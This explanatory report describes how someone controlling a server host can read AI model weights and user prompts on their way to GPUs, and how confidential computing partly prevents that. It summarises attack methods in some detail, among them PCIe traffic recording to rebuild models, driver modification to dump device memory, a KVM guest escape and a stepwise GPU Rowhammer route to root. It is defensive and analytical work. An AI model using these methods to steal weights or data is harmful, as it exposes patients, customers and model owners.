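# How control of a host processor exposes data sent to GPUs and other accelerators

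## How work is sent to an accelerator and what the host can reach

An accelerator is a processor that takes over heavy, repetitive calculation from a computer's main processor, the CPU. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and large AI models run mostly on GPUs or on comparable chips such as Google's TPUs. An accelerator in a server normally relies on the computer that houses it, called the host, to fetch files and handle network traffic. The host's CPU, main memory and system software supply the accelerator's code, its data and the command to start. Nearly everything an accelerator handles therefore passes through the host, and whoever controls the host's most privileged software can normally read it on the way. Many organisations rent accelerators from cloud companies, so their data often passes through hosts that someone else controls.

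Suppose a hospital rents a server with four GPUs to run a language model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training. A doctor sends the model a prompt containing a patient's notes and asks for a summary. In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026, *Breaking the Ice*), so the weights take up 140 GB. The serving software splits them across the four GPUs, 35 GB on each, because a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU released in 2022, has only 80 GB of its own memory.

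### The path of a request

The weights have to reach the GPUs before the hospital can send anything. According to *InstantInfer* (2026), which proposes a faster method, the server traditionally reads the weights piece by piece from disk into main memory and then copies them to GPU memory. The CPU does much of the start-up work. Kabakibo and colleagues timed vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, as it started a 3-billion-parameter model on an H100. Start-up took 20.32 seconds, and the CPU limited the speed of four of the six steps.

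The copy in main memory can remain after the model has loaded. Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory to speed up the next read, and Kabakibo and colleagues ran their main loading tests with the model files already in memory. *DeepServe* (2025) describes a system for serving models on neural processing units. Its cluster manager predicts which models will soon need more capacity and loads their weights into main memory in advance. A full, unencrypted copy of the hospital's 140 GB model may therefore stay in host memory long after the GPUs have their own.

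Data is often copied once more before it reaches the GPU. The operating system may move ordinary memory around or swap it out to disk, so a GPU cannot safely read from it directly. The driver, the software that operates a device, first copies the data into a temporary "pinned" buffer that stays in place, then transfers it to the GPU from there, as NVIDIA explains to developers. Programs can skip this step by requesting pinned memory from the start, as NVIDIA's *Unified and System Memory* (2025) describes. Huawei's *Host Page-Locked Memory Usage* describes the same intermediate buffer for the company's Ascend accelerators.

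The transfer uses direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes main memory without the CPU copying the data. Miller, Henderson and Jelinek describe the sequence in the Linux kernel's *Dynamic DMA mapping Guide*. The driver sets up a buffer in main memory and gets an address that the device can use to reach it. The driver then tells the device to start, typically by writing to the device's registers, which the CPU can access as if they were memory. The data crosses PCIe, the standard link between a host and its accelerators, into the accelerator's own memory, called device memory.

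On many machines the device's addresses pass through an IOMMU, hardware that translates them into real locations in main memory and limits which locations the device can reach. It does not protect the user's data from the host. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that a GPU can reach only the memory of the virtual machine it belongs to, at addresses that the hypervisor has entered in the IOMMU. The host's system software sets these limits, and someone who controls that software can read the buffer with the CPU, without going through the IOMMU.

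Once the weights are in place, the doctor's prompt arrives over an encrypted connection. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes several processes that share the work. The API server receives the request and splits the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words. Another process schedules requests, and each GPU has a worker process that runs the model on it. With four GPUs, vLLM therefore runs six processes, all on the host's CPU. The network encryption must also end on the host, either in the API server or in a program just in front of it, because the software cannot split encrypted text into tokens. Converting the text to tokens does not hide it, because the server needs access to the conversion table, an ordinary file of between 1.8 and 27 MB in the 22 models that Kabakibo and colleagues examined.

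The GPUs then compute. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of NVIDIA's security design, points out that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext in device memory for a GPU to process them. The answer returns to the host as tokens. The host turns the tokens back into text, encrypts it for the network and sends it to the doctor.

On an ordinary server with an encrypted disk and encrypted connections, the hospital's data is open at these points:

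| Place | Weights | Prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Encrypted | Absent, unless the server keeps logs |
| Network | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Main memory | Plaintext, often in the file cache as well | Plaintext, as text and as tokens |
| Pinned buffer | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| PCIe link | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Device memory | Plaintext while the model is loaded | Plaintext during computation |

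How much device memory the CPU can access depends on the hardware. Wang and Oswald (2024), in their survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, distinguish integrated GPUs, which share main memory with the CPU, from discrete GPUs, which have separate memory. Most server GPUs are discrete, but the distinction is becoming less clear. In NVIDIA's Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell machines, the faster NVLink-C2C replaces PCIe as the link between the CPU and GPU, and NVIDIA tells programmers that the CPU can directly access memory allocated on the GPU.

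### What each layer of software can read

Software on a server runs in layers, each depending on the ones beneath it. A breach in a lower layer can therefore bypass the security of any layer above, according to *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation.

An application such as vLLM can normally read only its own memory, but that memory includes every prompt it serves. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs below applications. It allocates memory to them and keeps them apart, so it has access to all memory. Device drivers usually run with the kernel's privileges too. On Linux, the administrator account, root, can ordinarily load new code into the kernel, so an attacker with root can in most cases read any memory the kernel can.

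A rented server is usually a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer that shares a physical machine with others. Software called a hypervisor runs the virtual machines. The hospital has its own kernel inside its virtual machine, while the cloud company's kernel runs underneath. In a common arrangement called pass-through, the hypervisor assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine, whose own driver operates them. Even if the hospital has sole use of its GPUs and its kernel has no security flaws, the cloud company's software underneath can still read the virtual machine's memory. In the Linux kernel document *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao describe the host's traditional access to a virtual machine's data as "unlimited".

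Firmware, the software built into the machine's components, runs at a still lower level and starts the computer before any operating system runs. Part of it stays active afterwards in System Management Mode, a CPU state that the operating system does not control. Large servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that technicians use to repair machines remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that on a conventional server, a technician who logs in to this controller gets full access to everything in the machine, including a virtual screen and keyboard and the ability to update firmware.

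The traditional Linux threat model, as Reshetova and Bilbao summarise it, assumes that the attacker is in an application, on the network or at an external port such as USB, and that the hardware and firmware can be trusted. This suits a company that owns its machines, but it offers little to the hospital, because someone else owns everything below the hospital's virtual machine.

### Data in use, and the attempt to protect it

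Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in the memory of a machine that is working on it). Encryption protects the first two well, but an ordinary program has to decrypt data before computing on it, which leaves the decrypted data, and often the key, in memory. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, states in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that even with data encrypted at rest and in transit, a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but the Confidential Computing Consortium rates it as slow and tightly limited in data size, which makes it a poor fit for a 140 GB model.

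Confidential computing instead uses hardware to shut the system software out. Its basic unit is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area where outsiders cannot view data or change either the data or the running code. The Consortium lists the host's operating system, its hypervisor, its administrators and the owner of the building's equipment among the possible outsiders. It defines a TEE as providing only "a level of assurance" of these protections, which leaves room for failure.

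A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that holds an entire virtual machine. AMD's CVM technology is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. As Gu and colleagues describe, the processor gives each CVM its own temporary key, and circuitry in the memory controller encrypts data written to main memory and decrypts it when it is read back. The hypervisor still starts and stops the machine and allocates its processor time, but it should find only ciphertext if it reads the machine's private memory.

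The hospital cannot see any of this remotely, so it relies on attestation for evidence. The hardware produces a report containing the processor's model, its firmware version and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software that the CVM started with. It signs the report with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The hospital releases its decryption keys or its patients' notes only after checking that the signature is valid and the hash matches the one it expects. It needs the hash to connect the report to its own software, because a valid signature alone, ANSSI observes, shows only that a genuine TEE produced the report somewhere.

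The trusted computing base is the set of all parts that must work correctly for a security promise to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the hardware, the provider's operating system and hypervisor, and everything the customer runs on top. A CVM is meant to remove the provider's software from this set. In *Confidential Computing*, Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues therefore call the hardware manufacturer the only remaining point of trust. ANSSI accepts that CVMs are designed this way but disputes that customers can buy one that achieves it, because cloud companies often supply the firmware that starts the CVM and customers frequently cannot inspect or replace it. ANSSI judges that no current cloud offering of CVMs lets a customer check the whole chain of software from start-up onwards.

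A CVM's protection also stops at the CPU. By default, a GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the prompt and the weights must leave that memory before the GPU can use them. According to Reshetova and Bilbao, a misbehaving host fully controls the data passing between a CVM and its devices. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an untrusted hypervisor can leak these transfers unless the GPU has its own confidential mode turned on.

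### Three attackers

The Consortium describes its opponent as the "owner/operator/pwner" of a machine, where "pwner" is slang for someone who has taken it over. It matters in practice which of the three the hospital faces.

An outside intruder who has gained root on the host, perhaps by escaping from a neighbouring customer's virtual machine, works entirely through software. The intruder can read whatever the compromised layer can read, but has to avoid detection by the cloud company's staff and may lose access at the next update.

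A dishonest operator, whether a rogue employee or the company itself, does not need to break in. ANSSI notes that a malicious administrator controls the creation of workloads and can alter them before they start, as well as read or write their memory as they run. The operator can also choose which machine the hospital gets and what firmware it runs. Once the intruder or the operator controls the kernel, hypervisor or firmware, they count as a privileged host attacker. Neither can be stopped from switching the server off, and confidential computing does not try to prevent that.

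Someone with physical access can attack the memory modules, the circuit board, or the PCIe slot. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that devices for recording all traffic on a PCIe link are common in the industry because engineers use them to debug new chips. A cloud company's technician may well have both an administrator's password and a key to the server room, so the same person can be both operator and physical attacker.

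The sources disagree about how much physical tampering confidential computing should withstand. The Consortium includes "basic" attacks in its scope, such as monitoring a bus, plugging a hostile device into a port, and cooling memory chips so that their contents fade slowly and then extracting the data. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access, such as probing a chip with an electron microscope. ANSSI says that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets altogether. Products also differ in the comparison by Bertani and colleagues, where Intel's TDX covers the extraction of data from cooled memory and AMD's SEV does not. A hospital worried about a technician tampering with its rented server would have to read the threat model of that server's processor.

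## Reading an accelerator's data on an unprotected host

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that most AI models in service run without confidential computing, but gives no count. On such a server, a privileged host attacker can read the hospital's data in several places. The easiest to read is the model file. Even if the disk is encrypted, the kernel decrypts the file for any program with permission to read it, which root has. An attacker with root can copy the 140 GB model like any other file, including the names and dimensions of its layers.

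Reading the prompts takes slightly more work. vLLM's API server holds each prompt in memory as text, and root can inspect a running program's memory through Linux's debugging interfaces. Running vLLM in a container, a package that isolates a program but shares the host's kernel, does not prevent this, because root on the host can also read the memory of programs inside containers.

### From driver calls to device memory

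If the hospital loads the model over the network and keeps no file on the server, the attacker can wait for the data to move. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the path it takes to the GPU. The AI software calls CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs. CUDA turns each call into commands and hands them to the driver, which submits them to the GPU over PCIe. An attacker who substitutes a modified driver or CUDA library can record every copy to or from the GPU, along with its size and destination, and can save each pinned buffer before new data overwrites it.

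A hypervisor sees a virtual machine's memory as numbered blocks, called pages, and has no list of the files or programs they belong to. But the virtual machine's kernel keeps tables that record which pages belong to which program, and the hypervisor can read these tables because they are in the same memory. It can also pause the machine and save all of its memory to disk, a standard function that administrators use for backups. The attacker can then search the copy for patients' notes.

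Whoever controls the host can also reach the GPU's own memory. A PCIe device can offer up to six address ranges through which the CPU accesses its registers and memory. In *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) used a 1 MB window of this kind on NVIDIA GPUs to change the GPU's internal tables while a program was running. Software on the host can move this window to any part of device memory.

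Copying large amounts of data through a 1 MB window is slow, so Zhang and colleagues also added a function to NVIDIA's official driver. The function used the GPU's copy engines, the circuits that normally carry out DMA transfers, to send device memory to the host, where a program saved it to a file. It could read any physical address on the GPU, including memory that belonged to other programs. The GPUs they studied included two server models, the A100 and A30. For the hospital, a full copy of device memory would contain the model's weights and whatever the model was computing from patients' notes at that moment.

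Zhang and colleagues worked on machines where they controlled the GPU's driver. They did not test whether a hypervisor could read a GPU that it had passed through to a virtual machine. A hypervisor very likely could, because it decides which machine gets the GPU's address ranges and can map the same ranges for itself.

An attacker who controls the host's system software can use any of these methods without a flaw in the accelerator. The copy engines are designed to move data at the driver's command, and an ordinary GPU does not check whether the hospital or an attacker controls the driver, so NVIDIA has no bug to patch.

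### How long a theft takes

Copying a large model takes little time on data-centre hardware. A 16-lane PCIe 4.0 link carries 32 GB per second in each direction, according to Jain and colleagues. At that full nominal speed, with no other traffic or protocol overhead, copying 140 GB (140 billion bytes) would take about 4.4 seconds. The hospital's server could take less time because the H100 uses PCIe 5.0, which is nominally twice as fast.

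| Route | Speed | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Four PCIe 4.0 links in parallel, 35 GB on each | 32 GB/s per link | 1.1 seconds |
| One PCIe 4.0 link | 32 GB/s | 4.4 seconds |
| One PCIe 4.0 link at the speed Jain and colleagues achieved | 1.07 GB/s | 131 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s network | 1.25 GB/s | 112 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s network | 0.125 GB/s | 19 minutes |

Copying can be much slower in practice than the nominal speed, as the third row shows. Jain and colleagues took about 45 seconds to copy 48 GB out of a GPU, roughly a thirtieth of the rate the link could support. Even at that rate, the attacker would copy the hospital's model into main memory in just over two minutes and send it over a 10 Gbit/s network in about two more.

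Serving a model leaves ample bandwidth on the link for copying data. Jain and colleagues recorded a peak of 6 GB per second while the model was loading and low use afterwards. A copy made while the model is serving requests might therefore not slow it noticeably.

A cloud company could make weights harder to steal by limiting outgoing traffic. At 10 Mbit/s, the 140 GB would take 31 hours to leave, which gives staff time to notice. The limit would give patients almost no protection, because a 10-kilobyte prompt would still leave in 8 milliseconds. It would also not stop an operator who copies the model to a disk and carries it out.

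### Rebuilding a model from PCIe traffic

In the Hermes attack, presented at USENIX Security in 2021, Zhu and colleagues recovered complete neural networks from the traffic between a host and its GPU. They considered a different victim from the hospital, a company that sells devices, such as surveillance equipment, with its private model inside. The buyer has the device on the premises and wants the model without paying the yearly licence fee. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the host was well protected, with an encrypted disk and even a TEE on the CPU, so they attacked the link instead. They placed a commercial PCIe analyser, which records everything on the link, between the host and the GPU.

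The recording contained the weights in plaintext, but they were hard to use because NVIDIA had not published the format of its GPU commands, replies arrived out of order, and the traffic contained no labels for the type of layer each computation belonged to. Zhu and colleagues first prepared on networks they knew. They learned to recognise the commands by sending known data to a GPU many times and looking for it in the recordings. They then used NVIDIA's profiling tool to match each small program that ran on the GPU with the type of layer it computed, and stored the matches in a database.

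The attack recorded the traffic while the victim model classified a single image. It then put the packets in order by matching requests to replies, and kept only the commands that moved data or started a computation. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, running on the oldest GPU tested, about 20,000 of more than a million packets were useful. Each command that starts a computation contains the addresses of its inputs and outputs. If one computation's output was another's input, the two layers were connected, and the database supplied their types. The addresses of the weights led back to the earlier command that had copied them to the GPU, and that command's data contained their values.

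Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three consumer GPUs, the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. Each rebuilt model scored exactly the same as its original on 10,000 test images:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy of original and copy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 544,522 | 98.25% |
| VGG16 (small photographs) | 15,001,418 | 93.59% |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 274,442 | 91.45% |

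Rebuilding took between 5 and 17 minutes. The hospital's model is about 4,700 times larger than the largest of these models. The analyser could store 4 GB in each direction, and a 500 MB version of VGG16 already produced slightly more traffic than that. Zhu and colleagues suggested using an analyser with 64 GB of storage or recording a model in several passes. The server also sends a language model's weights over the link only once, when it starts. A technician who attached an analyser afterwards would record prompts and answers, but would have to wait for a restart, or cause one, to get the weights.

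Hermes shows that everything needed to run a model passes over an unencrypted link. It is a physical attack, so it does not demonstrate what an attacker can do by controlling the host, but a privileged attacker on the host can take the same data before it reaches the link. This is far easier, because most of the work in Hermes went into recovering the types and order of the layers, which the host's software already has in readable form.

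### Scrambling the weights

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to make raw recordings and memory copies less useful. They added about 300 lines of code to vLLM and PyTorch, the library vLLM uses to run neural networks. These programs normally place a model's weights in long, unbroken stretches of device memory, in roughly the order the model uses them. CloakLM instead loads the layers in random order. It also scatters the 2 MB pages that hold the weights across device memory and can move them again later. The GPU's address tables track the new locations, so the model runs as before. CloakLM can also fill the PCIe link with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

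The tests used NVIDIA L40S GPUs and three language models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, CloakLM reduced the share of weight memory in unbroken stretches from 91% to 2%. Jain and colleagues then copied device memory and tried to put the pages back in order, testing each arrangement against a known correct answer from the model. They could reassemble up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reassemble even 64 MB in that time with it. The dummy traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

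Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in serving from CloakLM once a model was running, apart from a pause whenever the pages move. The dummy traffic lengthened start-up by 9.1 seconds for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds for the largest, a little over a second per billion parameters. At that rate, the hospital's model would take about 80 seconds longer to start.

These results are weaker evidence about real attackers than the numbers suggest, partly because *CLOAKLM* misdescribes the earlier work it defends against. Jain and colleagues credit *TunneLs* with stealing device memory from an uninvolved host through idle PCIe capacity, without running anything on the victim's host. In *TunneLs*, Zhang and colleagues instead reported an attack on Multi-Instance GPU, an NVIDIA feature that splits one GPU among several customers. They found that the customers' portions of the GPU, which are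 supposed to be isolated, shared a cache of address translations. A program in one portion could slow down a program in another by filling that cache, and the two could use the delays as a signal. This is a covert channel, a hidden route between two cooperating programs, so the attacker must already have a program running on the victim's side.

The channel carried up to 31 kilobits per second with about 99.8% accuracy on a commercial cloud. It could leak a password or an encryption key quickly, but leaking the hospital's weights would take about 14 months. Zhang and colleagues could copy all of device memory only with the modified driver, which they built as a research tool and ran on the GPU's own host.

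Jain and colleagues write that they obtained the memory copies for CloakLM's main result with the *TunneLs* technique, which requires a modified driver on the host. Yet their threat model assumes that the host's operating system and GPU drivers are trustworthy. An attacker who could make such a copy would already have access that this threat model rules out.

That attacker might not need to guess the page order either. Zhang and colleagues found the GPU's address tables in their copies of device memory and could extract all of them. These tables record where each page of a program's memory lies, so the attacker should be able to use them to undo CloakLM's scattering. Each layer would then be whole again, though the layers would still be in random order. Jain and colleagues did not test this attack, and their threat model excludes anyone who can read the tables.

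Jain and colleagues' test against Hermes has a similar weakness. They had no PCIe analyser, so they simulated the traffic, and their target was a small network that sorts images into two classes. Loading the layers in random order reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. But *CLOAKLM* describes an attack that depends on layers arriving in order, whereas in Hermes, Zhu and colleagues worked out the order by following addresses from one computation to the next. Random loading would not obviously stop that. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the commands could reveal the order, but argue that modern servers leave little to observe because they record the sequence of computations once and replay it. That may be true, but they did not test it.

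Jain and colleagues state that CloakLM does not defend against someone who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, and that "such adversaries can defeat any software-only layout defense." The host holds the original model file, runs the software that scatters the pages, and handles every prompt in plaintext. CloakLM could still hinder an outsider who gets a partial copy of device memory without the address tables, but it does not protect the hospital from its cloud provider.

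### Which accelerators can shut the host out

To keep the host out, the accelerator itself must at least encrypt the data it exchanges with a CVM and block the host from reading device memory. NVIDIA introduced this protection with the H100. Wang and Oswald's 2024 table of widely used GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Arm and Qualcomm lists confidential computing as a feature of the H100 alone. Earlier NVIDIA server GPUs in the table, such as the V100 and A100, leave offloaded data open to the host.

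NVIDIA has since extended the mode to its Blackwell GPUs and to Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-scale system. Besides a supported GPU, the mode requires a CPU with AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX and a hypervisor that supports it, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*. When the mode is off, data on an H100 is as exposed to the host as data on an A100.

It is less clear whether AMD's GPUs protect data from the host. AMD advertises that its MI350P GPU, combined with its EPYC 9005 processors, protects data in use inside TEEs, but this could mean that the TEE covers the GPU and the link to it or only the CPU. AMD (2026) lists secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and unspecified "hardware-based protections" for the newer MI400 series, which it launched in July. Encrypting the links between GPUs does not protect data on its way from the host, and the announcement does not name a confidential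 mode. AMD mentioned confidential computing when it presented the chips at the Hot Chips conference, but ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives no details.

AMD's processors can in principle use a technology called SEV-TIO to connect a confidential virtual machine (CVM) securely to a GPU. According to AMD's white paper, SEV-TIO works with any device that supports TDISP, an industry protocol for attaching trusted devices. A customer therefore needs to know whether a particular AMD GPU supports TDISP and whether the cloud provider has enabled it.

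Google has taken a different approach with its TPUs. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a Google service that runs Gemini models on sensitive data from people's phones. The service's CPU servers use CVMs on AMD processors, while its TPUs run on what Google calls a hardened platform, which it says offers privacy and security "comparable to a typical TEE". The platform is based on security hardware that Google introduced with Trillium, its sixth TPU generation. It runs only software that has passed attestation, and nobody, including Google's administrators, can open a command line on the machines.

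Users of this service still have to trust Google more than a TEE's design would require, because Google's internal systems check the attestation. The company plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence in a later release. It commissioned a review from the security firm NCC Group (2025), whose ten consultants spent 100 working days on the project. They examined the hardened TPU platform but not the AMD-based one. Google's description covers only its own service, so a hospital that rents TPUs to run its own model cannot assume the same protection.

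Google Cloud (2026) built a serving platform with Intel and NVIDIA for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices. A hospital considering other hardware, such as Amazon's Trainium or Intel's Gaudi, should ask the provider whether the chip encrypts its link to the host, whether it blocks the host from device memory, and whether the hospital can check both through attestation. A general promise of "encryption" is not enough, because it may refer only to the disk and the network.

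## How attackers gain control of the host

An attacker who wants to read a host's memory usually starts with far less than root access, such as a customer account with a rented virtual machine, a container, or permission to run programs on a shared GPU. The attacker can then look for a flaw in the hypervisor, the GPU driver, the container tools, the memory chips, or the server's firmware. The cloud company's administrators can control the host without exploiting a flaw.

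### Escape from a virtual machine

A hypervisor confines each virtual machine to its own part of main memory. In November 2026, the security firm Terra Security published a way to bypass this confinement in KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, through a flaw identified as CVE-2026-99312. Terra's researchers rented a virtual machine from the cloud company DigitalOcean and read about 127 GB of the host's memory from inside it, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). On a shared server, that can include memory used by other customers' virtual machines.

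For each virtual machine, KVM keeps a table that translates the machine's memory addresses into locations in the host's memory. The processor finds the table through a pointer. Some hosts also let a customer run a second virtual machine inside the first (nested virtualization). The processor uses a different pointer while the inner machine runs, and KVM restores the outer machine's pointer when the inner one stops.

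KVM skipped that last step if a reset signal called INIT stopped the inner machine. The outer machine then kept running with a pointer to memory that the kernel had already freed. Once the kernel reused this memory, the attacker could fill it with false entries pointing to any page of the host's memory, and the processor followed them as if they were the real table.

On DigitalOcean, the researchers only read memory. They tested writing on their own server, which had no other customers, by changing 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory from inside a virtual machine. An attacker who can change a running kernel can take over the host, so the second test matters more than the first, as KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) also argues. Neither test targeted a GPU workload, but the same flaw should expose the pinned buffers and any cached copy of a model's weights on a GPU server, because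 the host's memory would include them.

The attacker must control a virtual machine on a host that has an AMD processor and nested virtualization turned on. Terra's researchers had root inside their virtual machine, as cloud customers normally do. Intel hosts are safe from this flaw because KVM always intercepts the reset signal on them. Many of the cloud providers Terra surveyed had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD, but the kernel's security team notes that it is on by default, according to KBY Technologies.

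The fix makes KVM reset its memory-management state at every INIT. The maintainers learned of the flaw on 21 October and merged the fix on 2 November. Corrected kernels (6.12.118, 6.18.64 and 7.3.5) came out on 17 November, the day before Terra published its research. DigitalOcean patched its hosts while they were running, but KBY Technologies found Debian's stable releases still vulnerable on 21 November. Operators without a corrected kernel can turn off nested virtualization. A customer such as the hospital normally cannot see which kernel the host runs and has to rely on the provider.

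The kernel's security team scored the flaw 8.8 out of 10, while the Linux vendor Red Hat gave it a preliminary 5.6. The Hacker News reports that Red Hat counted only the risk of a crash. That is hard to reconcile with the 127 GB of data that the researchers read. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw outside research.

Two similar flaws became public earlier in 2026. In July, *Januscape* (Kim, 2026) reported an escape from KVM that worked on both Intel and AMD hosts. The bug was 16 years old, and developers fixed it by adding one line (University of Michigan, *Januscape Linux flaw*). In September, *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a flaw on hosts with Arm processors. All three escapes depend on nested virtualization, so a cloud company can avoid them by not offering it. A 2022 security patch for another nested-virtualization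 bug introduced CVE-2026-99312, because it switched to the outer machine's settings but did not switch the pointer.

### Flaws in GPU drivers and container tools

Containers offer a shorter path to the host because they share its kernel. To use the GPU, a program in a container sends requests to its driver, which usually runs inside that kernel, so a flaw in the driver can give the program the kernel's privileges. Pass-through is safer in this respect because each customer's virtual machine has its own driver. An attacker who exploited that driver would control only the virtual machine's kernel and would need a second flaw to reach the host.

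The tools that set up containers can also contain flaws. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit configures containers to use GPUs, which requires privileges on the host. In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a container escape vulnerability in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. Huawei Cloud's *Notice of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit Container Escape Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists it as critical.

NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, disclosed a breach on 6 December 2026. It said attackers had exploited vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU drivers to get into containers in Gwangju and had installed malware. It also found malicious code on some hypervisors, and signs that some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses. The company runs the National AI Data Center in Gwangju, and its data centres together hold more than 1,000 H100 GPUs, according to Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud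 Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing*.

NHN Cloud has not named the driver, its version or the flaws, as KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) emphasises. NVIDIA had disclosed five high-severity driver flaws on 30 September, but ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) notes that nobody outside the investigation knows whether the attackers used any of them. NHN Cloud logged the first attempt on 29 November and is still working out when the attackers succeeded.

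It is also unclear how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors. They may have used a driver flaw for this step as well, or they may have used stolen administrator access. Stolen access would fit NHN Cloud's response, which included disabling part of a compromised management tool and revoking privileges that it believed had leaked.

Press accounts differ on whether the attackers stole data. A headline for Fadilpašić's *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (2026) states that the provider "says no data stolen". According to ThreatRoundup, the provider has said only that it has not confirmed a leak of personal data, and it is separately notifying affected customers about data leaks. No published evidence shows that the attackers read model weights or prompts, although control of a hypervisor would have let them do so on an ordinary virtual machine.

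### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

An attacker can also exploit a physical weakness in DRAM, the type of memory used in both hosts and GPUs. DRAM stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a grid of rows. Opening one row many times in quick succession drains charge from the rows beside it and can flip their bits before the chip next refreshes them. Through this effect, called Rowhammer, a program that reads its own memory very fast can change data it has no permission to access.

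Lin, Qu and Saileshwar first showed the effect on an NVIDIA GPU in *GPUHammer* (2025). They attacked the GDDR6 memory of an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They found about 16 flips per gigabyte and used them to reduce the accuracy of AI models. The attack corrupted data but did not give them control of the GPU or the host.

Three attacks published in 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, went further by flipping bits in the GPU's own address tables, called page tables. In Lin, Yan and colleagues' *GPUBreach* (2026), the attack proceeds as follows:

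1. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the GPU, without special privileges, and searches device memory for rows whose bits flip under hammering.
2. The program requests and releases memory in a pattern that leads the driver to place one of the program's own page tables in such a row.
3. Hammering flips a bit in that table, so that one of the program's addresses leads to another of its page tables. The program can now rewrite the table and thereby read and write all of device memory.
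4. The program changes a field in the table that states whether an address lies in device memory or main memory. The GPU then uses DMA to reach the host's memory on the attacker's behalf.

The third step is enough to steal a model from a shared GPU. Without needing root on the host, Lin, Yan and colleagues leaked weights from a language-model server that was using the same GPU and recovered the secret key in 44 of 1,000 runs of a cryptographic program.

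The IOMMU setting determines what the attacker gains in the fourth step. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can reach all of main memory, including the kernel's record of which user a program belongs to. Changing that record to root gives the program root's privileges. If the IOMMU is on, the GPU can reach only the buffers that the driver shares with it.

GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU by corrupting messages in those shared buffers. The driver used a length value from a message that normally comes from the GPU's management processor, without checking it. A false length made the driver copy too much data and overwrite its own pointers, which let the attackers write to any address in the kernel and open a root shell, a command line with full control of the host. Lin, Yan and colleagues found dozens of other places where the driver uses such values without checking them. Their attack assumes that the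 attacker has already learned the kernel's location in memory through a side channel.

### How the four attacks compare

NVIDIA's main advice against GPU Rowhammer is to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits used to detect and repair memory errors. On cards like the A6000, ECC repairs one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detects two. The early attacks caused so few flips that two rarely fell close together, so ECC stopped them. ECC takes up about 6% of the card's memory and reduces its speed by up to 10%. Lin, Yan and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

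*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame ECC by hammering the rows next to its target more often. Memory chips detect frequently opened rows and refresh their neighbours early, so an attacker also has to open decoy rows to divert this defence. Earlier GPU attacks opened the decoys as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor favours the rows next to the target, opening them about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. On four cards with ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for the strongest earlier attack on a GPU.

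With that many flips, some fall within the same 16 bytes. Lin, Qu and colleagues turned on ECC on an A6000 and hammered four of its memory banks, or sections. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. In the missed error, three bits had flipped together. ECC treated them as a single flipped bit and changed a fourth, which left the data wrong without any warning.

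Lin, Qu and colleagues gained root with both kinds of error. The undetected error left the program running, so they could use the GPUBreach method even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the GPU stops all programs in about 10 milliseconds, which is too little time for the GPUBreach method. With the IOMMU off, however, the program can gain root in under 1 millisecond, and it keeps it after the GPU has stopped.

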